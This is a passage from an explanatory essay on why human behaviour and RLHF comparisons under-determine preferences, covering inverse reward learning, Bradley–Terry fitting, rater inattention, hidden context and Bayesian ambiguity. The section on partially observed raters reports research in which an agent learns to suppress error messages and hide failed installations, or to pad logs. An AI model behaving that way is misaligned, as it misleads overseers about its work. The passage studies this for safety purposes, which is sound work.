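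We have already seen rewards that fit the original gym member's trips to the gym at β = 0.9 but would keep her at home at β = 0.5. With larger rewards, a difference of 0.01 in β is enough to change the best policy. An observer who wrongly assumes β = 0.89 could infer rewards of 0 for staying at home, 178 for leaving home, −21 for staying at the gym and −200 for leaving it. At β = 0.89, these rewards fit everything she does. But if someone later corrects β to 0.9 and keeps the same rewards, the best policy is to leave the gym and stay at home.

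A mistake about the person's beliefs can have the same effect. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, a walker crosses slippery ground, where an attempt to step right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. The walker's reward could be 1 for each of these moves, or it could be −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they lead to the same behaviour on slippery ground. On dry ground, where every step goes where the walker intends, stepping right earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second. An observer who did not realise that the walker expected to slip could therefore get the sign of the reward wrong.

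These are worst cases. The false gym rewards are far larger than the true ones, and a smaller error in β would need even larger rewards to do the same damage. An observer who preferred modest rewards would not choose the false ones, and one who kept using 0.89 would still advise her to go to the gym. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their results, but the observer would have to be sure that the restricted set still included the true one.

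They also prove that, under softmax, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. For example, someone who very slightly prefers the gym behaves almost exactly like someone who very slightly prefers home. If the assistant mistakes one for the other, the person loses little by her own standards, because she hardly cares which she does.

Nobody has shown how large the errors would be for real people. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse writes that if small errors in the behavioural model lead to large errors in the inferred reward, researchers should probably give up on inferring preferences from behaviour.

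### Evidence from outside ordinary behaviour

Asking the woman what she wants doesn't resolve the ambiguity by itself. Speaking is also an action, so a complete policy includes what she would say in answer to any question, and every degenerate pair can reproduce it. Her words are evidence about her wants only if the observer assumes some connection between the two. Suppose she says that she wishes she went to the gym more. If she would say this 80% of the time when she wants to exercise and 30% of the time when she doesn't, an observer who began at even odds should now be 73% sure that she wants to. But if she would say it 80% of the time either way, because people with gym memberships are expected to, the observer should stay at even odds.

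The assumption can be weak, since she would only have to be somewhat more likely to say something when it is true. But Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that people often do not say what they really want. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention evidence that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. The observer therefore needs to know both when to trust her and how much.

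Brain data might reveal more than behavior does, because two people with the same policy can be thinking different things. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she decides to call. She may want money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

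If we could read Alice's thinking as a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose. This would get around the theorem, which covers only what people do, but we would need to know what each part of the program stands for. Brain signals don't come labeled "chance of winning", as a programmer's variables might. To find the signal for wanting something, a scientist would have to compare brain activity with cases where people's wants were already known, and those cases would again depend on an assumption about what people want.

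Evolution could explain why people plan as they do. Many apparent biases may be efficient shortcuts for a brain with limited time and energy, at least in our ancestors' environment, and this could help the observer judge which planners are more likely. Evolution is less useful for finding out what people want. Resting whenever possible may have helped our ancestors save energy, but that does not show that the woman would rather rest than exercise. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider certainly false.

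People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. They might be about which rewards are more likely, or about what counts as roughly rational. One of Gorman and Armstrong's examples is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry with you, and that this is bad. Another is that a person's moral values should take priority over their tastes.

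Shared judgements are probably the best source of such assumptions, but agreement does not make them correct. A whole culture can misread the same behaviour, and different cultures disagree. There are also too many of these assumptions to write down. Gorman and Armstrong therefore suggest that a machine could learn people's values only if it had at least some examples labelled by people. But labelling is also human behaviour, so the machine would need a behavioural model of the people who gave the labels.

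## What do human comparisons of AI outputs reveal?

AI companies collect labels on a large scale by asking people to compare answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Engineers fit a reward function to many such choices, usually using a model of rater behaviour that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. They then train the AI to give answers that score highly under the reward function.

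### The Bradley–Terry model

Let r(A) and r(B) be the rewards of answers A and B. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

This is the softmax formula for a single choice between two options. Dividing by the chance of the opposite choice and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = r(A) − r(B).

The left-hand side is called the log odds. It is 0 when raters split evenly, 1 when 73% prefer A, and 2 when 88% do.

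If the model is true, unlimited comparisons identify every reward up to an added constant, as long as a chain of comparisons links all the answers. Suppose 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. Then A's reward is 2 higher than C's, even if nobody has compared A with C. The model also predicts that 88% would prefer A to C, so a direct comparison could show that the model is false.

### Close answers and hidden differences

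Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, allows for raters who have little time and notice some differences more easily than others. The log odds then become

log odds = default + attention × true difference in reward.

The true difference is how much better a rater would judge A to be after considering everything relevant. Attention is a number, zero or higher, that can vary from one pair of answers to another. The default covers anything else that affects the choice, such as which answer comes first or sounds more confident. The formula is based on rational inattention, a theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of gathering information.

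Suppose 55% of raters prefer program A to program B, so the log odds are 0.2. Perhaps A is only slightly better, by 0.2, and raters can see this easily (attention 1). Or perhaps B has a security flaw that makes it worse by 4, but few raters read far enough to find it (attention 0.05). In both cases, A's lead under the Bradley–Terry model is 0.2.

Low attention also makes labels less informative. If there are no defaults and attention times the difference is 0.2, Xing's bound implies that engineers need at least 82 labels to tell which program is better with at most a 5% chance of error. If attention falls to a tenth of that level, the minimum rises to about 8,100. A company could reduce this sampling error by paying for more labels, but no number of labels would show whether the 0.2 comes from a small difference or a large one that raters missed.

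Defaults make the problem worse. For any rewards v and any levels of attention, we can choose

default = observed log odds − attention × [v(A) − v(B)]

for each pair, and the result will fit the data perfectly. For example, B could really be the better program by 3. With attention at 0.5, this would lower the log odds by 1.5, and a default of 1.7 in favour of A would bring them back to 0.2. The identified set therefore contains every possible reward function, as it did when the observer allowed every possible planner.

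If we can rule out defaults, the majority must be right about every pair, because attention is never negative. The comparisons then show which answer in each pair is better but not by how much. An exact tie doesn't show which is better, since the two answers might be equal or raters might have given the difference no attention. A company could try to remove some defaults by showing the answers in random order, but this can't remove a default toward a confident tone, because the tone is part of the answer.

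### Right majorities, wrong ranking

The Bradley–Terry model can rank answers incorrectly even when every majority is right. Xing gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, no defaults, and a small positive number ε.

| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Share preferring the better answer if ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
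| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

C might contain an obvious mistake that B avoids, for instance, while A's advantages are subtle. No set of scores fits all three rows, since the first and third imply that A should beat C by 6ε. The standard method still finds the scores that come closest. When ε is small and raters see each pair equally often, it makes each answer's total lead over its rivals match the total of its observed log odds. With C's score set to 0, this gives

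2r(A) − r(B) = ε + ε = 2ε
2r(B) − r(A) = 5ε − ε = 4ε.

The solution is r(A) = 8ε/3 and r(B) = 10ε/3, so the fitted reward ranks B above A. The ranking is still wrong at ε = 0.4, where the exact scores are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. An AI trained on these scores would learn to give answers like B, although most raters correctly prefer A to B.

The error depends partly on which comparisons the company collects. The direct comparison puts A ahead of B by ε, but the two comparisons with C together put B ahead by 4ε. For small ε, A comes out ahead only if raters compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs.

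### The cycle test

Xing proves that a single score per answer can fit the log odds exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In the Bradley–Terry model, the sum is zero because the rewards cancel. In the example, it is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε.

Scores can pass the test without being the true rewards. If raters always favour a familiar format by the same amount, that bonus behaves like extra reward and cancels around every loop, so the test doesn't detect it.

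Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The data covered 57,477 contests between 64 models. Xing dropped ties (31% of the total) and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Sampling error alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

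A single score per model fits these votes closely but not exactly. After correcting for sampling error, the misfit was only about 0.0013 bits per vote, where a bit is the information in one fair coin toss. The result also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

The cause is less clear, because each log odds figure pools votes from many people on many prompts, and pooling can create cycles even if everyone pays full attention. Xing found the largest excess on coding prompts, where checking an answer takes effort, but that result could easily be due to chance. There was no excess on mathematical prompts, which the attention explanation doesn't easily account for, because mistakes in mathematics can also be hard to spot.

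### Response times and gaze

Since researchers can't separate attention from reward using choices alone, they have looked for other signals. Response times are an obvious candidate because, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out, they take almost no effort to collect.

Suppose a woman picks A over B 60% of the time because she likes A slightly more, and picks B the rest of the time because she likes B far more. On average she values B more, yet the Bradley–Terry model would rank A higher. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so her choices of B would be quick and her choices of A slow. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) proves that when response times meet a simple condition, we can infer which option someone prefers from their choices without assuming anything about the form of the noise.

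Xing used data from an earlier experiment to test what response times reveal beyond the choices themselves. In the experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference in closeness was known. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and by how much, but almost none (0.0001 bits) about the size of the difference alone. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

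The same difference also affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. People seemed to default to the bar they looked at longer. Looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, about as much as a one-step improvement in the bar. People may look longer at what they are about to choose, so this doesn't show that looking caused the choice.

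Xing suggests that response times could help to distinguish near-ties from large differences that raters fail to resolve, but this seems optimistic for differences that raters don't notice at all. In the standard drift-diffusion model of response times, evidence drifts towards the better option until it reaches a threshold. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets the speed of the drift equal to the difference in reward, so choices and times together reveal that difference. But if inattention slows the drift, the times depend on attention multiplied by the difference, just as the choices do. A rater who never finds the security flaw will take as long over the two programs as if they were equally good.

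### Better outcomes or better decisions?

When raters compare sequences of actions, the observer also has to know what the raters are comparing. Most researchers assume that people add up the rewards within each sequence. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people instead judge how good the decisions were. In one of its examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher total reward so far, but most people would probably prefer the second.

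They measure the quality of decisions by regret, here the long-run reward that a sequence's actions give up compared with the best available actions:

regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)],

where the sum runs over the steps in the sequence and V and Q assume perfect choices later. The rater then follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with minus the regret in place of the reward.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret, covering every pair of sequences of a given length, always identify the optimal policies. A sequence has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked sequences show which actions are optimal in each state. The result holds with or without noise, and even if the observer doesn't know the discount factor.

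Comparisons based on summed reward can fail in three ways:

- Without noise, they may not reveal whether a risk is worth taking. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chances, and refusing it gives 0. A rater ranks winning above refusing and refusing above losing. The ranking would be the same if the prize were 9, but then refusing would be the better choice.
- Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change comparisons between sequences of equal length. But if a task ends when the agent reaches a goal, changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step makes it best never to arrive.
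- If each sequence is a single step, the comparisons reveal nothing about the discount factor.

However, comparisons based on regret identify less about the reward itself. Earlier, the gym member's comparison of one step of staying at home with one step of leaving separated her true reward from the shaped one, but only because she judged by summed reward. If she judges by regret, staying has a regret of 9 − 8.1 = 0.9 under both rewards, so she picks leaving 71% of the time either way. Potential shaping never affects regret because it changes V and Q by the same amount. An assistant could learn from her answers that going to the gym is best for her, but not whether she enjoys being there.

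Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people to find out which model describes people better. The participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, earning money for reaching the destination and losing it for hitting a sheep, and then compared pairs of short routes. The regret model typically assigned about 57% probability to a person's choice, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for a coin toss. With few comparisons, policies learned with the regret model were also more often close to optimal, but with several hundred, both models did well.

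This supports the regret model over the summed-reward model, but neither predicted individual choices well. The researchers also told participants what everything was worth, so the study shows how people turn known rewards into comparisons. People may judge differently when nobody has told them what to value.

### Training the raters

Researchers can try to get people to conform to a preference model instead of changing the model to fit them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tried three ways of doing this in the same delivery game.

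| What the researchers changed | Aiming for summed reward | Aiming for regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showed each route's summed reward or regret | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Taught people to calculate it | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Taught it in one game, then tested in another | Clear shift | No shift |
| Reworded the question | Small shift | Too small to distinguish from chance |

The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, and the others had only nine or ten. Calculating regret seemed to tire people, which may explain why they did not carry it over to a new game. For the last row, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to draw attention to expected outcomes moved people towards regret instead.

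Closer agreement between people's answers and a model usually led to better reward functions, but not always. People who had learned to add up rewards did so more consistently than the control group, yet their answers produced worse reward functions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identification problems with summed reward.

The researchers say their methods change how people express their wants, not the wants themselves. That is reasonable for the delivery game, where everyone already knew what a coin or a sheep was worth. Training them was like telling survey respondents to report their income before tax, which changes their answers but not their income. Such training would also help a rater who knows what she wants from a chatbot but is unsure what the question means.

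But people may not have a settled preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to one wording of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another wording. These are extreme cases, but in one dataset raters gave scores at least 15 points apart to about 20% of near-identical pairs.

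Such errors do not simply average out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters in a dataset of harm ratings gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing these raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The study does not show that the new verdicts were better, and consistent raters can still be wrong.

If someone has no settled view, training would give them an answer rather than reveal one they already held. It would also make their answers more consistent, so they would look more like genuine preferences. A better check than consistency would be whether the answers predict what people later choose for themselves when nobody is reminding them of the rule they were taught.

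The reworded questions also measure different things. Someone can think that buying a winning lottery ticket had a good outcome but was a bad decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of judgement. An observer would learn more from both than from either alone, provided they record which question each person answered.

### Differences between raters

Companies usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward function to all of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is.

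In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. Suppose reading about it makes 80% of users worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20% better off by 20 units each. Including the information benefits users by 3.2 units on average, but 80% of them prefer the answer without it, so the fitted reward is higher for leaving it out.

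If the poorer students gained only 2 units each, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average rewards from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

They also show that if raters see every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average chance of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. This explains the ranking reversal above. At ε = 0.4, A beats each rival 60% of the time, while B beats A 40% of the time and C 88% of the time, for an average of 64%, so B ranks above A. Under the Borda count, raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

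Noise in each person's choices does not solve the problem once the company has pooled those choices. Suppose 70% of raters value an answer at 1 more than the alternative, and 30% value it at 4 less, so the average is −0.5. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, 73% of the first group and 2% of the second choose the answer, so 52% of all raters choose it. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that the fitted reward can be higher for such an answer than for the alternative, no matter how strongly the minority objects.

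Recording who made each choice would help, because the second group's near-unanimity would then show how strongly its members felt, at least if both groups' choices were equally noisy. Rankings may help too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that identifying them requires each rater to rank at least three answers.

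Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a range of rewards to each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, with no labels showing which were which. The standard method scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Judging each answer by the low end of its fitted range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The ranges show where raters disagree, but they aren't enough to determine whether the Pell Grant information does more good than harm.

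### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a single attentive rater with stable preferences may not see everything the AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an AI agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. The agent can run the installation with error messages switched off. If the installation fails, the log shows nothing, and the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the software. A rater who isn't suspicious enough will prefer a log without errors to one that shows an error, and training on those comparisons will teach the agent to hide errors.

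A rater can also be too suspicious. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, the rater may assume that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to produce long logs as proof, even though the rater would rather not read them. Lang and colleagues prove that when training on such comparisons leads to the wrong policy, the agent makes its work look better than it is, accepts a worse result to avoid being underrated, or both.

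An observer who knew exactly what the rater believed on seeing each log could only partly correct for this. Suppose the log records a successful installation, and the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that error messages were switched off. From the rater's choices, the observer can infer only the average value of the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. If that average is 9, success might be worth 10 with messages on and 0 with them off, since 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. But values of 0 with messages on and 90 with them off would give the same average. An agent trained on the second reward function would learn to switch error messages off every time.

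Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best, and Lang and colleagues show that acting on the wrong reward can lead to arbitrarily large losses. How much ambiguity remains depends on the task, though. In their example with the long logs, the rater's choices and known beliefs identify the total reward of every sequence up to a constant. In such cases, a small mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred totals.

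They tested the correction on four simulated cases in which the standard method learned the wrong policy. Accounting for the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three of them, although they attributed one of the three to luck because the comparisons had not determined the answer. Nobody knows a real rater's beliefs exactly. A company could pay some raters to inspect everything the agent did. It could also let raters ask the agent whether it had switched off the error messages, but they would then need a reason to trust its answer.

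## Does ambiguity fade as evidence accumulates?

A rater's comparisons, a surgeon's bets and a gym member's habits can each fit several explanations, no matter how much of the same data an observer collects. But observers usually start with some idea of which explanation is more likely. A Bayesian observer expresses this as a prior, which assigns each explanation a probability, and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Two Bayesians with different priors often end up agreeing after seeing enough of the same evidence. When they still disagree, the remedy depends on why.

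### What the evidence never revises

Split what the observer doesn't know into two parts. Let φ be whatever fixes the probability distribution of the data, and let θ be the rest. In the night bus survey, φ consists of the response rate and the share of yes answers among the people who reply. θ is the share of silent residents who want the bus. The prior then has two parts as well: p(φ), and p(θ | φ), which is what the observer would believe about the silent residents after learning everything about the replies. The probability of the data depends only on φ, so Bayes' rule gives

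p(φ, θ | data) = p(φ | data) × p(θ | φ).

The data have changed the first factor but left the second as it was before the survey. Dale Poirier analysed this kind of updating in a 1998 paper on revising beliefs in unidentified models, and Moon and Schorfheide worked out its implications for large samples in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (2012).

Suppose two officials read the same replies, but one expects 20% of the silent residents to want the bus and the other expects 90%. After unlimited letters, both are certain that 70% of residents answer and that 60% of those say yes, which is 42% of all residents. The first official then estimates support at 0.42 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.48, and the second at 0.42 + 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.69. They still disagree about whether a majority wants the bus, and more letters would not narrow the gap.

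A Bayesian's opinion about the silent residents can still change. Suppose a third official assumes that support is ten points lower among silent residents than among those who reply. She expects half the replies to say yes, so she first estimates the silent group's support at 40%. When 60% of the replies say yes, she raises her estimate to 50%. The replies changed her estimate for the silent group only because she assumed the ten-point gap, which the survey did not test.

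Data can rule out values outside the identified set. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* proves, for a common class of economic models, that the probability of values clearly outside the set shrinks exponentially fast, while values inside it always keep some probability. According to *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016), the data determine the set, but beliefs about the values within it depend on the prior.

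This makes it easy to mistake an assumption for a finding. An official who is sure that between 10% and 30% of the silent residents want the bus will be sure that citywide support is between 45% and 51%. That range covers only a fifth of the identified set, so it looks more precise than the data justify. Moon and Schorfheide show that the intervals Bayesians usually report can lie strictly inside the identified set even in very large samples. Frequentist confidence intervals, which must cover the true value in a fixed share of repeated samples, extend slightly beyond it. In ordinary problems, the two kinds of interval become nearly identical as the sample grows. Moon and Schorfheide therefore recommend publishing an estimate of the identified set and a description of p(θ | φ) next to any Bayesian interval.

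According to *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026), economists have found that in some applications, much of the apparent information in a Bayesian result came from the part of the prior that data cannot revise.

The officials would come to agree if the city collected data that depend on θ. Suppose surveyors visit 200 randomly chosen silent residents, all of them answer, and 40% want the bus. If each official gave their original view the same weight as ten interviews, their estimates of citywide support would now be 0.54 and 0.55.

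### Allowing every guess

Without such visits, an official could decline to choose a single p(θ | φ). Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, keep one prior for φ but allow every possible prior for θ given φ. For each value of φ, they find the lowest and highest values of the quantity of interest, then average each over the updated beliefs about φ.

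With 100 letters, for example, the city might get 42 yeses, 28 noes and 30 silences. If the official initially treated every split between these three outcomes as equally likely, the average lower end would be 43/103, or 0.417, and the average upper end would be 74/103, or 0.718. With unlimited letters in the same proportions, the ends would settle at 0.42 and 0.72. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove in general that this range of estimates converges to the identified set, or to the smallest interval containing it if the set has gaps.

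Allowing every prior may be too cautious. Few officials would seriously consider that every silent resident might want the bus. In *Estimation under Ambiguity*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) argue that a single prior and the set of all priors can both misrepresent what a researcher knows, and they propose an intermediate set of priors. An official who allows only average guesses from 20% to 60% for the silent group would get a range of 0.48 to 0.60.

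Evidence can even create ambiguity where there was none. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, considers a government deciding whether to adopt a policy that was tried in another population. The effect in the trial was either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and the effect at home would be within 1 of that. Suppose the government's priors differ in many ways but all imply that the average effect at home is zero, because the possible positive and negative effects cancel out. If the government learns that the effect in the trial was 2, the effect at home must be positive, but its average could be anything from 1 to 3, depending on the prior. If it instead relies on a study that has only a 75% chance of identifying the trial effect correctly, and the study indicates 2, the average could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5.

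### When ambiguity does fade

These results seem to conflict with a line of work in which ambiguity disappears. In *Learning from ambiguous urns*, Massimo Marinacci (2002) imagined somebody who repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and puts it back. The person doesn't know the mix of colours and starts with several priors about it. As the draws accumulate, every prior that gives the true mix some probability converges on it, and the ambiguity fades.

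Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, showed that ambiguity can fade even if the person never learns the truth. They measure ambiguity by the largest gap between what any two of the person's priors predict about the next observation, so ambiguity fades when this gap shrinks to zero.

Suppose the person believes the urn holds three balls, one or two of them white. One prior gives each possibility probability 1/2, so its predicted probability of white is 1/2. Another gives two white balls probability 3/4, so its predicted probability of white is 7/12. Each white draw doubles the odds in favour of two white balls, and each red draw halves them. After 20 white draws and 10 red ones, the odds have grown 1,024-fold under both priors, and their predictions differ by about 0.02 percentage points.

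The urn might actually hold five balls, three of them white. White would then come up 60% of the time, which neither of the person's hypotheses predicts. But 60% is closer to two-thirds than to one-third, so every prior would still converge on two-thirds. The ambiguity would be gone, but the person's prediction would be wrong. Ambiguity can therefore end without the person finding the truth, because it ends whenever the evidence overwhelms the differences between the priors.

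Marinacci and Massari also show that several hypotheses can survive without causing ambiguity, as long as they all make the same predictions.

### Predicting behaviour without learning the objective

Rewards that differ by potential shaping are hypotheses of this kind. An assistant might have narrowed the gym member's reward function to two candidates. Under the true reward, she enjoys being at the gym, and under the shaped reward, she enjoys setting off for it. Nothing justifies a single prior probability for the true reward, so the assistant allows any prior from 10% to 90%. Whatever she does is equally probable under both rewards, so Bayes' rule leaves every prior unchanged.

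This assistant faces no ambiguity by Marinacci and Massari's measure, because all its priors lead to the same prediction of what she will do next. But even after it has watched her for years, the probability it assigns to her enjoying the gym could still be anywhere from 10% to 90%. An observer's ambiguity about a person's behaviour can therefore disappear without reducing its ambiguity about what the person wants.

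The same split applies to choices over time in general, with the person's policy as φ and their reward function as θ. *Semiparametric Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2022) uses it to define a Bayesian's uncertainty about the identified set itself. The data revise beliefs about the choice probabilities, and those beliefs determine how likely each possible identified set is. As the choice probabilities become certain, so does the identified set, but the reward functions in it still differ as much as before.

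An assistant that judged its ignorance by how well it predicted the woman's actions would wrongly conclude that it had nothing left to learn. The ambiguity would return to its predictions as soon as the roadworks turned her journeys from home into a circle. She would then almost always stay at the gym under the true reward and almost never under the shaped one, so the assistant's estimate of the chance that she stays would range from about 10% to 88%, depending on its prior. If she knew about the roadworks and stayed at the gym even once, the probability of the true reward would be above 99% under every prior.

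Marinacci and Massari give an example of untested predictions using draws from an urn. An observer considers two hypotheses about the probabilities of colours a, b and c. The first is 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8, and the second is 1/2, 1/8 and 3/8. In fact, every draw is a. Both hypotheses explain this equally well, so observers who start with 30% and 70% confidence in the first hypothesis never change their minds. They predict b with probabilities of 20% and 30%, respectively, forever. If every colour had some chance of appearing on each draw, the surviving hypotheses would have to agree about the probability of every colour. As with the gym member, the observer needs to see a situation in which the hypotheses predict different things.

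### Urns that keep changing

In the night bus survey and the gym, unlimited data would be enough to learn their distribution exactly, and the doubt is about something that distribution doesn't determine. But sometimes observers cannot even learn the distribution of the next observation, because conditions keep changing in ways they don't understand. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, illustrate this with urns that each hold five balls, black or white. A fair coin decides the colour of one of them, the coin ball, and the agent doesn't know how the coin landed. The agent then sees one ball from an urn in each period.

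| Urn | The other four balls | Chance of black before any draws | Chance of black after many draws, 60% of them black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Two black and two white | 50% | 60% |
| Fixed | At least one of each colour, never replaced | 30% to 70% | 60% |
| Changing | At least one of each colour, replaced before every draw by a new administrator | 30% to 70% | 40% to 80% |

The fixed urn behaves like Marinacci's. At first an agent who dislikes ambiguity would rather bet on the known urn, but after enough draws she should be indifferent between the two. The changing urns all have a coin ball of the same colour, so she can hope to learn that colour, but not the colours of the other four balls in the next urn, because the next administrator will pick them without knowing what came before.

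Even a single draw has different effects in the two ambiguous cases. Suppose the first ball is black, and the agent doesn't rule out any explanation for it. The lowest chance she gives to another black ball rises from 30% to about 33% with the fixed urn, but only to about 31% with the changing urns. The rise is larger with the fixed urn because a black ball is evidence about all the balls left in it, while with the changing urns it is evidence only about the coin ball.

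Epstein and Schneider model this with a set of likelihoods. A likelihood gives the probability of each observation for a given value of θ, which here is the colour of the coin ball. Where a standard Bayesian has one likelihood, their agent has many, any of which might apply to the next draw. If the coin ball is black, the chance of a black draw is (1 + λ)/5, where λ is the average number of black balls among the other four and can be anything from 1 to 3. If it is white, the chance is λ/5. The chance of a black draw therefore ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 with a black coin ball and from 0.2 to 0.6 with a white one. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the agent eventually becomes certain of θ but still faces the whole range of likelihoods on every draw.

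In one application of the model, an investor is unsure about the average return on shares. The average each month is a constant that the investor can learn, plus a changing amount known only to be within some limit of zero. Longer records make the investor surer of the constant, but they never reduce the range of possible average returns below twice that limit.

The agent has to discard some explanations of the past draws to become certain about the coin ball. She drops any that make those draws less than α times as probable as the best-fitting explanation does, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, after three black draws out of five, the chance that the coin ball is black lies between 0.4 and 0.8. With α = 0.001, she discards fewer explanations, and her range is wider after 20 draws than after five. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* (2016) uses a similar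 rule for discarding priors, in which a "stubbornness" parameter controls how much ambiguity is left in the end. The remaining ambiguity can therefore depend on the agent's rule as well as on the evidence.

The agent may also reject the truth. Say the coin ball is white, and every administrator happens to add three black balls and one white one. Then 60% of the draws will be black, and Epstein and Schneider's agent will become certain that the coin ball is black. This happens because she can suppose, with hindsight, that an urn had three black balls among the other four whenever a black ball was drawn, and only one whenever a white ball was drawn. Under that assumption, 50 draws with 30 black are about 18 times more likely if the coin ball is black than if it is white.

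Cheng (2023), in *Improving Robust Decisions with Data*, identifies this flaw with an example about Netflix. Netflix knows that either every user has a 1/3 chance of liking a film, or each user has a chance of 3/5 or 1, but it doesn't know which users have which. The true chance is 1/3 for everyone, and 100 of the first 300 users like the film. Someone could then choose a pattern to match the results, assigning a chance of 1 to everyone who liked the film and 3/5 to everyone who didn't. The data are about 2,200 times more likely under this pattern than under the truth, so Netflix would discard the truth and recommend the film too strongly.

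Cheng's alternative is to keep every hypothesis whose average probability matches the observed frequency. This rules out the made-up patterns, because no mixture of 3/5 and 1 can average one-third. With the changing urns, we could conclude that the coin ball is black only if more than 60% of the draws were black. Between 40% and 60%, either colour is possible. The chance that the next ball is black would then lie between 20% and 80%, which is wider than the range in the table but doesn't depend on a convenient assumption about past urns.

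More draws would never remove the ambiguity about the next one. Inspecting the used urns would reveal the colour of the coin ball, which would narrow the range to 40 points. To narrow it further, the agent would have to look into the next urn before betting. Similarly, viewers' ratings depend partly on what they do offline, which Netflix cannot see. Even with many ratings, Netflix could learn viewers' lasting tastes only if it also knew something about the circumstances behind those ratings. To predict tonight's choice, it would need to know about tonight's circumstances.

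### Sources of unknown precision

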